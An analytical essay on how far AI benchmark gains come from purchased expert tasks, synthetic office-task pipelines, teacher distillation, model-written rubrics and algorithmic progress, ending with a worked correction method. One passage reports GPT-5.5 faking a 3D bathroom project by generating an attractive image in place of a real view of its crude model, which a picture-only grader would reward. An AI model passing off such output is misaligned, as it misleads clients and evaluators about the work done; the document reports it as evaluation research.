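Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between the two. Their main evidence is an early result from their own evaluations, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote when attempting open-ended AI research.

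A single round of rejected papers is evidence of a chasm, but weaker evidence that it is growing. Performance on open-ended work has also risen quickly on at least one measure, the Remote Labor Index, which gives models whole freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026. Success rates are still low. In June, Artificial Analysis tested models on 91 office tasks with thousands of disorganised input files, and the leader, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3 per cent of the tasks. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, used the newer Fable 5.2 and found its weak spots harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors.

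RL should produce a gap like this, because it improves whatever a grader can score. Open-ended work is also easier to fake. One project in the Remote Labor Index called for a 3D model of a bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model and used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of showing a real view of the model, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A grader that saw only the picture would have rewarded it. The Center built an automated judge that opens the files as a client would, but still concluded that human judges were necessary.

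### Open problems that AI has solved

AI's results in mathematics are the strongest evidence that training can produce ability well beyond the training tasks. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra had helped solve long-open mathematical problems by its launch. In November 2026 AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof came via Claude and is in Lean, a language in which software checks every step (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

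Nobody had an answer to any of these problems, so no data vendor could have sold one. Contamination therefore can't explain the models' solutions, though it is harder to rule out for a high score on FrontierMath. The solutions also show that models can do more than reproduce what specialists have already written down.

Specialists' work may still have contributed substantially. Mathematicians learn from thousands of exercises with known answers before they prove anything new. A model could do the same with purchased problems and reasoning traces, learning which methods suit which questions and when to abandon an approach. An open problem would then be a new task in a subject the model had practised heavily, which requires much less transfer than going from Sokoban to a shopping website.

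A small improvement from training can also make a large difference to what a model eventually proves. Suppose a model has a 0.01 per cent chance of proving some theorem in one attempt, and practice on expert-written problems raises this to 0.1 per cent. A benchmark that reports pass@1 would hardly register the change. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one proof in 5,000 attempts is

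1 − 0.9999^5000 = 39 per cent before the practice

1 − 0.999^5000 = 99 per cent after it

Lean can pick out the one correct proof among thousands of failures without knowing the answer. Nobody has an equivalent for a research plan or a chart, so someone would have to read all 5,000 attempts. Models are poor substitutes for that reader, since Hong found that they rated their own output above better work by people. A famous theorem is extremely hard to prove, but a proof is easy to check, so these results provide little evidence about whether gains carry over to the open-ended tasks in Kapoor and colleagues' distinction.

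The proofs don't show that buying expert-written mathematics was important, either. Models also learn from textbooks and research papers that mathematicians wrote for one another, and a developer can use Lean to grade attempts at problems that no specialist was paid to write.

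## How far models can replace the experts

No program can check a memo to a company's board the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. A developer who wants to train a model on office work without paying specialists therefore needs models to write the tasks, the files and often the grading criteria. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups did this on a large scale and reported big gains on benchmarks of professional work. But most of them trained a small model to imitate a stronger one, which may itself have learned from purchased expert work.

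### From a job title to a training task

The largest of these pipelines, *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), produced 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations. A pipeline starts from seeds because models that invent tasks freely keep returning to common occupations and generic analysis (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *GraphForge*). WorkFactory's seeds are an official list of occupations, a public directory of skills, and professional documents from the web. From a seed, a model writes a short description of a piece of work, such as choosing between four suppliers of shipping cartons.

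A model then creates the workspace and the request. WorkFactory's planner works backwards from the finished product. Recommending a supplier, for example, requires knowing each one's total cost, which depends on prices, setup fees and expected demand. The model finds files online that contain those facts, or writes new ones, and leaves the calculations to whoever attempts the task.

For grading, GraphForge's model writes a rubric and links each line to the files that a grading model should consult. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a similar pipeline, whose rubrics average 42 lines. WorkFactory doesn't use rubrics.

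A solver then attempts the task, seeing only what a worker would see. In the carton example, one supplier's quotation doesn't make clear whether the price includes freight, so the solver can't compare costs. A repairer adds a freight charge of $0.15 per carton, a reviewer checks that the repair doesn't reveal the answer, and the solver tries again. WorkFactory allows three rounds of repair before it discards a task. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fills all these roles in separate sessions, so they may all miss the same problems.

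The checks still find many errors. In one set of 5,000 tasks, a model had planned only which files to create, and the solver reported contradictions between files in 33 per cent of the tasks. Planning the individual facts as well lowered that to 26 per cent, and repair lowered it to 5 per cent.

The last steps are filtering and training. GraphForge kept only attempts that scored above 0.90 on their rubrics, which left 2,169 attempts from 3,638 tasks. WorkFactory mainly removed attempts that repeated themselves or produced nothing substantial. It compared the finished work with a weaker model's only for the longest 5 per cent of attempts, so no person or model judged whether the answer was right in most of its training examples. The smaller model then learns from the remaining attempts by supervised fine-tuning. With a reliable grader, a developer could use the same tasks for RL.

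### Gains on office benchmarks

WorkFactory and WorkGenesis both trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with 35 billion weights. It imitated attempts by a teacher model from Z.ai, which was GLM-5.3 for WorkFactory and GLM-5.2 for WorkGenesis. JobBench covers work that professionals would most like to delegate. GDPval-AA has a model choose the better of two pieces of work on 220 of GDPval's tasks, then converts the results into Elo ratings like those in chess.

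| Pipeline and benchmark | Before | After | Teacher | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkFactory, GDPval-AA | 879 | 1565 | 1646 | 89% |
| WorkFactory, JobBench | 28.91 | 62.35 | 66.35 | 89% |
| WorkGenesis, GDPval-AA | 1053 | 1352 | 1510 | 65% |
| WorkGenesis, APEX-Agents | 13.4% | 25.2% | 29.7% | 72% |
| WorkGenesis, JobBench | 14.99 | 25.19 | 33.79 | 54% |

A gain of 686 Elo points means the judge would prefer the trained model's work to the original model's about 98 per cent of the time. On WorkFactory's other two benchmarks, training closed 64 and 59 per cent of the gap.

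Readers can't compare ratings between the studies, because the researchers used different harnesses and pools of opponents. The same untrained Qwen model is rated 879 in one study, 1053 in another and 1261 in GraphForge. Training on GraphForge's much smaller dataset raised the model's rating from 1261 to 1362 and its score on a spreadsheet benchmark from 2.8 to 19.3 per cent.

Su and colleagues checked whether GraphForge's gains came from overlap with GDPval and found no shared files. They also compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's work from before and after training. Counting a tie as half a win, the trained version won 74 per cent of comparisons in occupations the training tasks left out and 69 per cent in those they covered.

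Familiarity with the harness may explain part of WorkFactory's GDPval-AA result, since Zeng and colleagues collected 94,077 of the training attempts in the harness that GDPval-AA uses. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), which describes another pipeline called WorkForge, measures the effect of training and testing in the same harness. On a benchmark run in one harness, a model trained on 8,000 attempts from that harness scored 24.2, while a model trained on attempts from a different harness scored 16.1. Familiarity is less likely to explain WorkFactory's JobBench gain, because only a sixth of WorkFactory's training attempts came from the harness used to run JobBench.

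Gains also depend on the starting model. WorkForge's data raised the GDPval score of a Qwen model that had not been post-trained from 45.5 to 73.6, but raised the score of an already post-trained Qwen model only from 79.4 to 82.4. Gains also shrink as the dataset grows. WorkFactory's first 5,000 tasks added 447 Elo points, and the last 35,000 added 13.

The closest comparison with purchased data is on APEX-Agents. Mercor's 1,928 expert-written tasks added 10 to 12 points to each of two Qwen models, one of which also had 35 billion weights. WorkGenesis's 20,000 synthetic tasks added 11.8 points, on a version of the benchmark that leaves out 28 tasks. But Mercor's models improved through RL, without a teacher model to copy. This suggests that synthetic tasks can improve a weaker model as much as expert-written ones, if a stronger model can demonstrate the work.

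### When models build the environment

Models can also write the software that a task runs in. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash build fast versions of five games and simulators. Using the model cost $0.05 for Pong, $3.26 for a physics simulation of a running robot, and $4.98 for a Pokémon card game. The largest, a Pokémon battle simulator with 55,000 lines of code, cost about $6, though the researchers extrapolated that figure from five of its roughly 30 modules.

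The model wrote all the code, while people wrote the prompts and designed the tests. The tests were essential. When the model could only compare complete runs of the robot simulation with the original, it failed after 42 attempts, because these comparisons didn't show which part of the physics was wrong. With tests for each component, it succeeded in five attempts. The tests also showed that an early version of the card game used the rules of a different one.

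Each of these environments also had a working program to imitate, so a copy could be judged by whether the same moves gave the same results in both. A developer copying Slack, however, can't inspect its code and has to decide which of its behaviours matter.

*GUI-GENESIS* (2026) comes closer to office software. Its pipeline generated 1,118 small app environments for $302.12, or 27 cents each. About 83 per cent passed the pipeline's own checks, and the researchers kept the rest too. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a fully loaded cost of $2.90 to $11.80 per environment across four domains, with software engineering the most expensive. Most of these environments contain a single task, so their cost is better compared with the price of an expert-written task, usually $200 to $2,000, than with that of a $300,000 copy of Slack.

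Synthetic office tasks are cheap too. WorkFactory used 11.7 million tokens to build each one. At an assumed price of $0.20 per million tokens, a task would cost $2.33 and the whole collection about $260,000. The same number of expert-written tasks would cost $22.5 million at $200 each.

### What the student inherits

People still contributed to all of these pipelines, though often long before they ran. GraphForge and WorkGenesis take their seeds from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and fill their workspaces with files that people wrote for real jobs. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes agents that turn old contests from the data-science site Kaggle into training tasks with hidden test sets. The contest organisers had already chosen the problem, the data and the measure of success.

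| Pipeline | Existing human work it uses | New human work, besides designing the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| WorkFactory | Occupation list, skill directory, professional documents | Reviewing possible overlaps with test tasks |
| GraphForge | O*NET, public files | Reviewing the 20 closest text matches with GDPval |
| WorkGenesis | O*NET, public files | Some manual inspection |
| WorkForge | Public files | Experts write reusable descriptions of how a job proceeds |
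| Sage-A1.5's contest tasks | Kaggle contests | People review the tasks before models attempt them |

WorkForge uses experts at an earlier stage, to describe procedures instead of writing single tasks. A teacher might describe how to test a class, compare the answers with a standard solution and group the errors. The pipeline can then apply that description to many sets of school materials. WorkForge made 16,665 environments in 40 fields this way, so each hour of an expert's time produced many more environments than it would have if the expert had written tasks one at a time.

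The least visible human input comes through the teacher model. Analysts think Surge AI sells to Z.ai, which makes both GLM teachers. If GLM-5.3 learned to value companies from tasks that bankers wrote, a student model trained to copy its spreadsheets gets some of the benefit without its developer paying a banker. Nobody outside Z.ai can measure how much of GLM's ability came from tasks bought this way.

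Zeng and colleagues measured how much the choice of teacher model matters. They had two teachers, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, attempt the same 30,000 tasks and trained a copy of the Qwen model on each set of attempts. The copy trained on GLM-5.3's attempts reached 1483 Elo, and the other reached 1248. The 235-point gap is almost three times the 81 points that better planning and repair of the tasks added in a separate experiment with 5,000 tasks.

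Writing the tasks seems to require less ability than demonstrating them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which built WorkFactory's tasks, has a rating of 1427, well below the 1565 that the 35-billion-weight student model reached. A developer may therefore be able to use a fairly cheap model to write the tasks but still need a very good one to demonstrate them.

### Tasks beyond the teacher

In WorkFactory and WorkGenesis, the student models scored below their teachers on every benchmark, so imitation is much less useful to a laboratory that already has the strongest model. A specialist can still write a reference answer to a problem that every current model gets wrong.

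A model can make some further progress by training on its own attempts. Su and colleagues had their trained 35-billion-weight student make up to four attempts at each of 2,000 new tasks. They kept the best attempt at each task if it scored above 0.95, then trained the student on the resulting 462 examples. Its score rose by 4 points on a benchmark of work with large collections of files, and by 1 point on spreadsheets. Changes on GDPval were too small to distinguish from noise. Choosing among the attempts at random gave worse results overall, so the grader's selection helped, but the grader was still GLM-5.2.

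RL doesn't need demonstrations if the pipeline creates each problem together with its answer. In *TRACE*, Kang, Suresh and colleagues used a model to study an agent's failures on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and identify four missing skills, such as searching records accurately. Another model then wrote a practice environment for each skill. A program generates the customer records and the correct final state together, so it can grade attempts at problems that no model has solved. RL in these environments raised a small Qwen model's score from 32.9 to 47.0 per cent, compared with 38.4 per cent after training in general-purpose synthetic environments.

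This also shows that a model can target a benchmark as closely as a vendor can, since the practice environments keep τ²-Bench's tools and rules. But the method requires that the program building a problem can also determine its answer. A program that creates a flight booking can determine which seat the customer should end up in. It can't generate the right advice to a board about a takeover unless someone has already decided which considerations count.

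### Judging the work

Models now also do much of the judging, including the comparisons that professionals made for the original GDPval. Comparisons and rubrics can show very different gains. When Zhu and colleagues also had models mark their student's GDPval work against rubrics, its average rose only from 82.61 to 86.66. The 299-point Elo gain from comparisons implies that the judge would prefer the trained model's work about 85 per cent of the time. The rubrics may have left little room for improvement, or the judge may favour something in the trained model's presentation that the rubrics don't score. Blind comparisons by professionals on a sample of the work would help separate these explanations.

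Models are also unreliable at writing rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a model's rubric checked only whether an answer named the right capital city, so an answer with another factual error got full marks. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that rubrics from an unassisted model match people's rubrics only moderately in meaning and share little of their wording, though different wording can be harmless.

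*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the job. Its pipeline drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds lines for requirements that the draft missed and deletes lines that reward the wrong answers. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert-written rubrics 9 per cent better than the best rival automatic method's scores did. That figure doesn't measure how much an expert would still add, and the researchers call expert-written rubrics the "gold standard".

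Rubricon's way of finding bad lines can also remove good ones, because it deletes any line that the weaker model meets clearly more often than the stronger one. If the stronger model overlooked Halden's share plan more often, perhaps because it checks routine files less carefully, Rubricon would delete the line that catches the mistake.

WorkGenesis can miss the same kind of error for a different reason. Its checker examines only the rubric lines that an attempt fails, and decides whether the solver, the task or the rubric was at fault. If the solver makes the same mistake as the rubric, the attempt passes that line, so the checker never examines it. WorkGenesis reports no remaining faults after three rounds, but its rules discard any task that still has a known fault.

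Su and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on faulty grading. They damaged the evidence behind individual rubric lines and found that deleting a whole worksheet lowered the line's score by 0.377 on a scale of 0 to 1, while changing numbers lowered it by only 0.022 and corrupting citations by 0.013. Scores on lines that should have stayed the same moved by 0.016 on average, so the grader barely detected wrong numbers. They attribute this to the limits of the grading model, GLM-5.2, and a stronger model might do better.

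Programs can catch some of what a grading model misses. WorkForge compares three models, each trained on 1,000 attempts selected in a different way. The model scored 15.6 on a benchmark of long tasks when a grading model selected the attempts, 14.9 when programs selected them by checking exact values, and 22.1 when both were used. Someone still has to specify the correct values for the programs to check.

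### Vendors' growth as evidence

Mercor's contractors earned about $410 million in the first half of 2026, assuming they received the reported two thirds of its revenue. That is more than the company's entire revenue in 2025. Some of the growth came from business that Scale AI lost, but AI developers are buying more human work than before, which is hard to reconcile with models replacing experts wholesale.

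Spending on experts can rise even as models replace some of their work. Suppose a laboratory trains on 20,000 tasks one year, half of them written by experts, and on 200,000 the next, of which experts wrote 20,000. Its spending on experts doubles while their share of the tasks falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Vendors are automating too. Rubricon comes from Handshake AI, which recruits experts for OpenAI, and Mercor's chief executive recommends using models to fill project folders. If a vendor cuts the expert time per task from eight hours to two and sells four times as many tasks, its payments to experts stay the same.

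Automation could increase demand for experts. Once models can generate hundreds of environments from a description of a job, an hour of a good specialist's time is worth more to the buyer. A fall in vendors' revenue wouldn't necessarily mean that models are replacing experts, since laboratories also do this work in-house. Expert hours per training task would be a better measure of substitution.

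## Separating data from algorithms and compute

Millidge suspected that most of what forecasters count as algorithmic progress came from better data, whether human-written or model-generated. Researchers have since tried to measure the contributions of data and algorithms separately, but mainly for pretraining and with models far smaller than commercial ones.

### Reading a compute-equivalent gain off two curves

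A scaling curve shows how a model's performance improves with more training compute. To compare an old training recipe with a new one, researchers plot a curve for each and choose a level of performance that both reach. The compute-equivalent gain is the compute the old recipe needs to reach that level, divided by the compute the new one needs.

In this made-up example, every 10 extra points on a benchmark requires multiplying compute by ten with the old recipe and by five with the new one.

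| Score | Compute, old recipe | Compute, new recipe | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 50 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |

The gain grows with compute because the new recipe's curve is steeper. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a gain function, which gives the gain at each level of compute, from a gain multiplier, which is that function's value at one level.

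Even at a fixed compute budget, the multiplier depends on which recipe's score is the reference. The old recipe scores 50 with 100 units of compute, and the new recipe could match that with 25 units, which gives a multiplier of 4. The new recipe scores 58.6 with 100 units, and the old recipe would need about 730 units to match that, which gives a multiplier of 7.3. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without the budget and the reference recipe.

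### Progress as what compute does not explain

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from models that developers have already released. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the effect of extra compute and b is everything else. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same algorithms and data throughout each generation. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of

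e^(0.297/0.168) = about 6

This method holds data fixed only within a Llama generation. Across developers and years, b includes changes in both data and algorithms. Suppose a developer buys tasks that raise a model's capability by 0.1 units, about a fifth of the frontier's annual gain, and uses almost no extra compute. The formula would give algorithmic progress of e^(0.1/0.168), or 1.8 times, even if the training method had not changed.

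The result is also sensitive to k. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives progress of about 4× per year, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, split the remainder further. They used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to estimate separate effects for compute, release period and developer, with a leftover for each model. They count high-quality datasets as part of the developer effect, but purchased data could appear in any term except compute. Tasks that many developers buy would add to the release-period effect, which captures shared progress. Tasks sold exclusively to one developer would add to that developer's effect, and tasks used for a single release would add to that model's leftover.

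Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared across developers improved results on MMLU-Pro as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it was equivalent to an 11-fold increase. Compute efficiency also varied much more between models from the same developer on the mathematics problems than on MMLU-Pro. Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers targeted mathematics, though better methods for mathematical reasoning could produce the same pattern.

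Their results also put an upper limit on data's contribution. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the best models' performance on MMLU-Pro, because the compute behind those models had grown almost 5,000-fold. But their sample ends in March 2025, before most of the spending on simulated offices.

### Estimates of yearly progress

Anson Ho, who led the Rosetta Stone study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times, though he warned that his guess might change from day to day. He prefers the term "software progress" because the figure includes gains from better data. The studies he reviewed, mostly of pretraining, give central estimates of 3 to 20 times a year.

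The range is wide partly because researchers have few suitable models to compare. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from that one comparison would imply that the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year.

Ho also doubts that algorithms alone could explain tenfold yearly progress. At that rate, efficiency would have improved a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs aren't very different. He thinks much of the progress came from better data, including synthetic data and the output of stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of training on a stronger model's output, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the teacher's training compute. Such gains look large partly because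 researchers usually leave out the compute used for the teacher.

Estimates are weakest for post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Ho found one yearly figure, a threefold gain, which Anthropic had given informally and without explanation. He and a colleague had also estimated a one-time gain of roughly tenfold from the first reasoning models.

### Crossing old and new recipes with old and new text

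An experiment from September 2026 closely resembled the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a public model recipe, which includes the network design and optimiser, and a public text corpus. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its makers trained a classifier to select useful text.

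The researchers trained models from scratch with between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations, the basic calculations used to measure compute. They kept the tokenizer and context length the same throughout and tested the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, replacing the 2019 corpus with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and changing the recipe gave 3.7.

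If the two gains were independent, making both changes would give the product. But the experimenters also measured the joint gain, which was 1.57 times a year. Over six years,

12.0 × 3.7 = 44 if the gains were independent

1.57⁶ = 15 as measured

Even at 1.65 times a year, the top of the reported error range, the combined gain is only 20-fold, so the two gains overlap. Once the 2025 corpus is in place, the new recipe multiplies the gain by only about 1.25 (15/12.0), while adding the new corpus to the 2025 recipe multiplies it by about 4 (15/3.7).

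The share of the gain attributed to data depends on which change comes first. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 92 per cent of the joint gain if the corpus changes first and 52 per cent if the recipe changes first, an average of 72 per cent. Data contributes more in either order, but the often-quoted comparison of 12.0 with 3.7 makes this result look more robust than it is.

The experimenters nevertheless describe the gains as mostly independent. They trained every combination of the seven recipes and seven corpora at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations. The sum of a recipe effect and a corpus effect explained 88 per cent of the variance in scores, leaving 12 per cent for interactions and noise.

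Both findings can be right, because effects that add up in benchmark points needn't multiply when converted to compute. Suppose new data adds 6 points, a new recipe adds 3, and both together add 9. If every curve rises by 5.5 points for each tenfold increase in compute, these gains match those from multiplying compute by about 12, 3.5 and 43. But if the curve with both improvements rises by 7.7 points per tenfold increase, the 9 points match only a 15-fold increase, approximately. The 88 per cent figure also describes all 49 combinations, while the joint gain depends on just two of them, the oldest recipe with the oldest corpus and the newest recipe with the newest corpus. The grid has only one training run per combination, so a real interaction between the newest recipe and corpus could be hard to tell from noise.

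The results also depend on the benchmark. The Pile, a corpus that includes research papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse on OLMES than the older OpenWebText. OLMES consists mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so patents and code may not have helped much. On a coding benchmark, the ranking of the corpora and the 12.0 figure could well be different.

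*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, arrives at a similar figure by guesswork. A small model called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about 1/600 of the training cost. The essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. The author chose these factors, which multiply to exactly 600, to show that such a split was plausible, so they only weakly support the experiment's result.

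### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues examined algorithms more closely but did not vary the data, training all their models on the same web corpus, C4. They measured prediction loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that come next. When they removed newer features from a small model one at a time, most had contributed less than a factor of 2. Here too, the gains overlapped. All the changes together, including the move to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models), gave a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold.

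Other gains grew with compute. Compared with the LSTM, the main earlier design, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extended to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the gain is 352 times. A better way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of text, known as Chinchilla scaling, adds 3.7 times. Those two changes make up 88 per cent of the total gain of 3,360 times on a logarithmic scale. (This figure has no connection with the 88 per cent in the crossed experiment.)

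A forecaster who measures steady algorithmic progress may therefore partly be measuring the growing benefit of one old invention as training runs get larger. The size of that effect is very uncertain, because Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million weights. When they changed the difference between the two curves' slopes by a quarter in either direction, their estimate of the total gain ranged from 485 to about 36,000 times. The 3,360 figure comes from a revised version of the paper. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the work, summarised the first version as attributing 91 per cent of the gains at a 2025 budget to the same two changes, and Epoch AI quoted a total of more than 20,000 times from it.

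An earlier study, also led by Ho, estimated 22,000-fold progress from 2012 to 2023, about 6.5 times more than Gundlach and colleagues can account for. Better data might explain the gap, but so might better tokenizers or many small innovations. Fogelson, a co-author, has said they don't claim that data must explain it.

The crossed experiment probably understates the importance of recipes at large scale. As its experimenters point out, many changes in model design were valuable because they stopped large training runs from failing, and a run of 10¹⁹ operations doesn't need most of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* refers to current training runs of about 10²⁶ operations, ten million times as many.

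The value of filtering text may shrink with scale. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results at low compute and the best at high compute, provided the model was large enough. They predict that the same could happen with an archive of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 10,000 times the compute Forethought mentions, so filtering may remain useful for some time. The finding applies only to removing text. A commissioned bank valuation adds material that the web archive may not contain, and nobody has tested whether the value of such material also shrinks with scale.

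### Why prediction loss misses chosen data

Loss is useful for comparing algorithms that train on the same text, but it is a poor measure of data bought to teach a particular skill. A thousand valuation tasks could make a model much better at valuing companies and hardly change how well it predicts ordinary web pages. A study that measured loss on those pages would show almost no benefit from the tasks.

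In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found, across more than 6,000 saved versions of models, that changing the pretraining data substantially altered how well a model with a given loss on general text did on benchmark questions. Replacing the Transformer with Mamba, a very different design, had little effect on benchmark performance at a given loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, likewise use loss as a guide to ability only while the training data stays the same.

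The crossed experiment avoided this problem by using benchmarks, but benchmark results are less regular. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing results and found that performance on downstream tasks closely followed a simple scaling trend in only 39 per cent of cases. This makes it harder to measure a gain by comparing two benchmark curves, especially when the curves have to be extrapolated.

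Small models are also sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, the researchers could not see the scaling curve when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and the curve became accurate only when they tried 256. The crossed experiment adjusted mainly the learning rate, so a recipe could look worse than it is because its other settings were poorly chosen. The researchers who ran it say the uncertainty in the recipe gains is probably larger than their error bars show.

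### The experiment nobody has published

These studies provide little evidence about purchased expert work. The experiments concern pretraining at small scale, and the crossed experiment explicitly excludes data from human experts. The estimates from released models include some effects of post-training but can't isolate them. Forethought knows of no work that gives the compute-equivalent gain from RL at different levels of compute. Mercor's comparison of its data and algorithm changes also didn't fully separate their effects.

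A suitable experiment would train a model on each combination of old or new tasks and an old or new post-training method. The old tasks could be 2,000 public mathematics and coding problems from 2024, and the new ones 2,000 expert-written office tasks from 2026. The old method could be GRPO as DeepSeek first described it, and the new method a current version with better averaging and filtering of rollouts. Each task would keep its own grader, and every model would use the same repaired harness.

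Researchers would have to count rollouts, grading and weight updates as compute. Otherwise a method that made twice as many attempts would look better because it used more compute. They would train each of the four combinations at three compute budgets, to get a curve for each instead of a single score, and repeat each run three times. They would also put equal effort into tuning each combination.

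The researchers should choose the starting model as carefully as the tasks. In experiments on mathematics, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL mostly helped a model choose among reasoning patterns it had already learned in pretraining. A model that had never seen such patterns might gain little from excellent tasks. But a recent model may already have trained on similar tasks, since laboratories reuse successful rollouts in mid-training. The researchers should therefore use two starting models, one from before 2024 and one recent, each with published training data.

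They would test every model on held-out tasks from both sets and, most importantly, on new assignments from working professionals.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| New tasks help with either method; new methods add little | Most of the "algorithmic" gain in post-training is data, and a developer can buy much of it |
| New methods help with either task set; new tasks add little | The usual label is right, and rivals can get the gain by copying the method |
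| Both help, but together they give less than the product | The gains overlap, so the share due to data depends on which change comes first |
| Neither helps much without the other | No percentage split is meaningful |
| New tasks help only on held-out tasks of the same kind | The purchase targeted a test and did little for other work |

The multiplier may also be undefined. If training on the old mathematics problems never brings a model up to a given standard of office work, no amount of compute used on them would match training on the new tasks at that standard. The researchers would then have to report the difference in points at each compute budget.

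Testing whether experts had to write the new tasks would require a third set of 2,000, written by models and covering the same office work. If training on it worked as well as training on the expert-written set, the benefit would come from the choice of subject, which is much cheaper to copy.

The basic experiment is affordable for a large laboratory. One round of practice on a modest model costs roughly $24 per task, as estimated earlier, so a pass through 2,000 tasks costs about $48,000. The 72 runs, each lasting a quarter of a pass, one pass or four passes, would cost about $6 million, and the expert-written tasks perhaps $2 million more. The total is about a fifth of what Thomson Reuters spent on developing its own model. Laboratories may already have run a similar experiment privately, since they have the tasks, the older methods and a strong interest in knowing which to pay for.

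## Reading a benchmark gain and extending it into a forecast

Until a laboratory publishes an experiment like that, readers have to judge from outside how much of a new model's benchmark gain would appear in other work. They can often use published scores to make a rough correction in five steps, which the invented example below illustrates.

### A correction in five steps

A developer announces that its new model scores 65 per cent on a public benchmark of spreadsheet work, up from 36 per cent for its previous model.

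The two scores come from different harnesses, so a tester reruns the old model in the new harness, with the same limit on tokens per attempt. It scores 40 per cent. The harness and compute budget therefore account for 4 of the 29 points, which leaves the gain from 40 to 65 per cent to explain.

It helps to know whether practice material was on sale. Two vendors' catalogues that predate the new model list tasks in the benchmark's format. That doesn't prove that the developer bought any, but it makes training aimed at the benchmark likely enough to check for.

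**A reader can look for a newer or private test of the same skill.** An accounting firm has its own spreadsheet test, which it has never published or sold. The old model scores 38 per cent on it and the new one 50.

**Compare the two gains.** Percentage points are a poor unit for this near the ends of the scale, because going from 90 to 96 per cent removes more than half of a model's remaining errors but adds only 6 points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, allow for this. The gains are

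ln(0.65/0.35) − ln(0.40/0.60) = 1.02 on the public benchmark

ln(0.50/0.50) − ln(0.38/0.62) = 0.49 on the private test

so the second gain is about 48 per cent of the first. (Going from 90 to 96 per cent is a gain of 0.98, almost as large as going from 40 to 65.) If the public score had risen by only 0.49, it would have reached 52 per cent. On this estimate, about 12 of the 25 points reflect a broader improvement in spreadsheet work, and the other 13 are specific to the benchmark.

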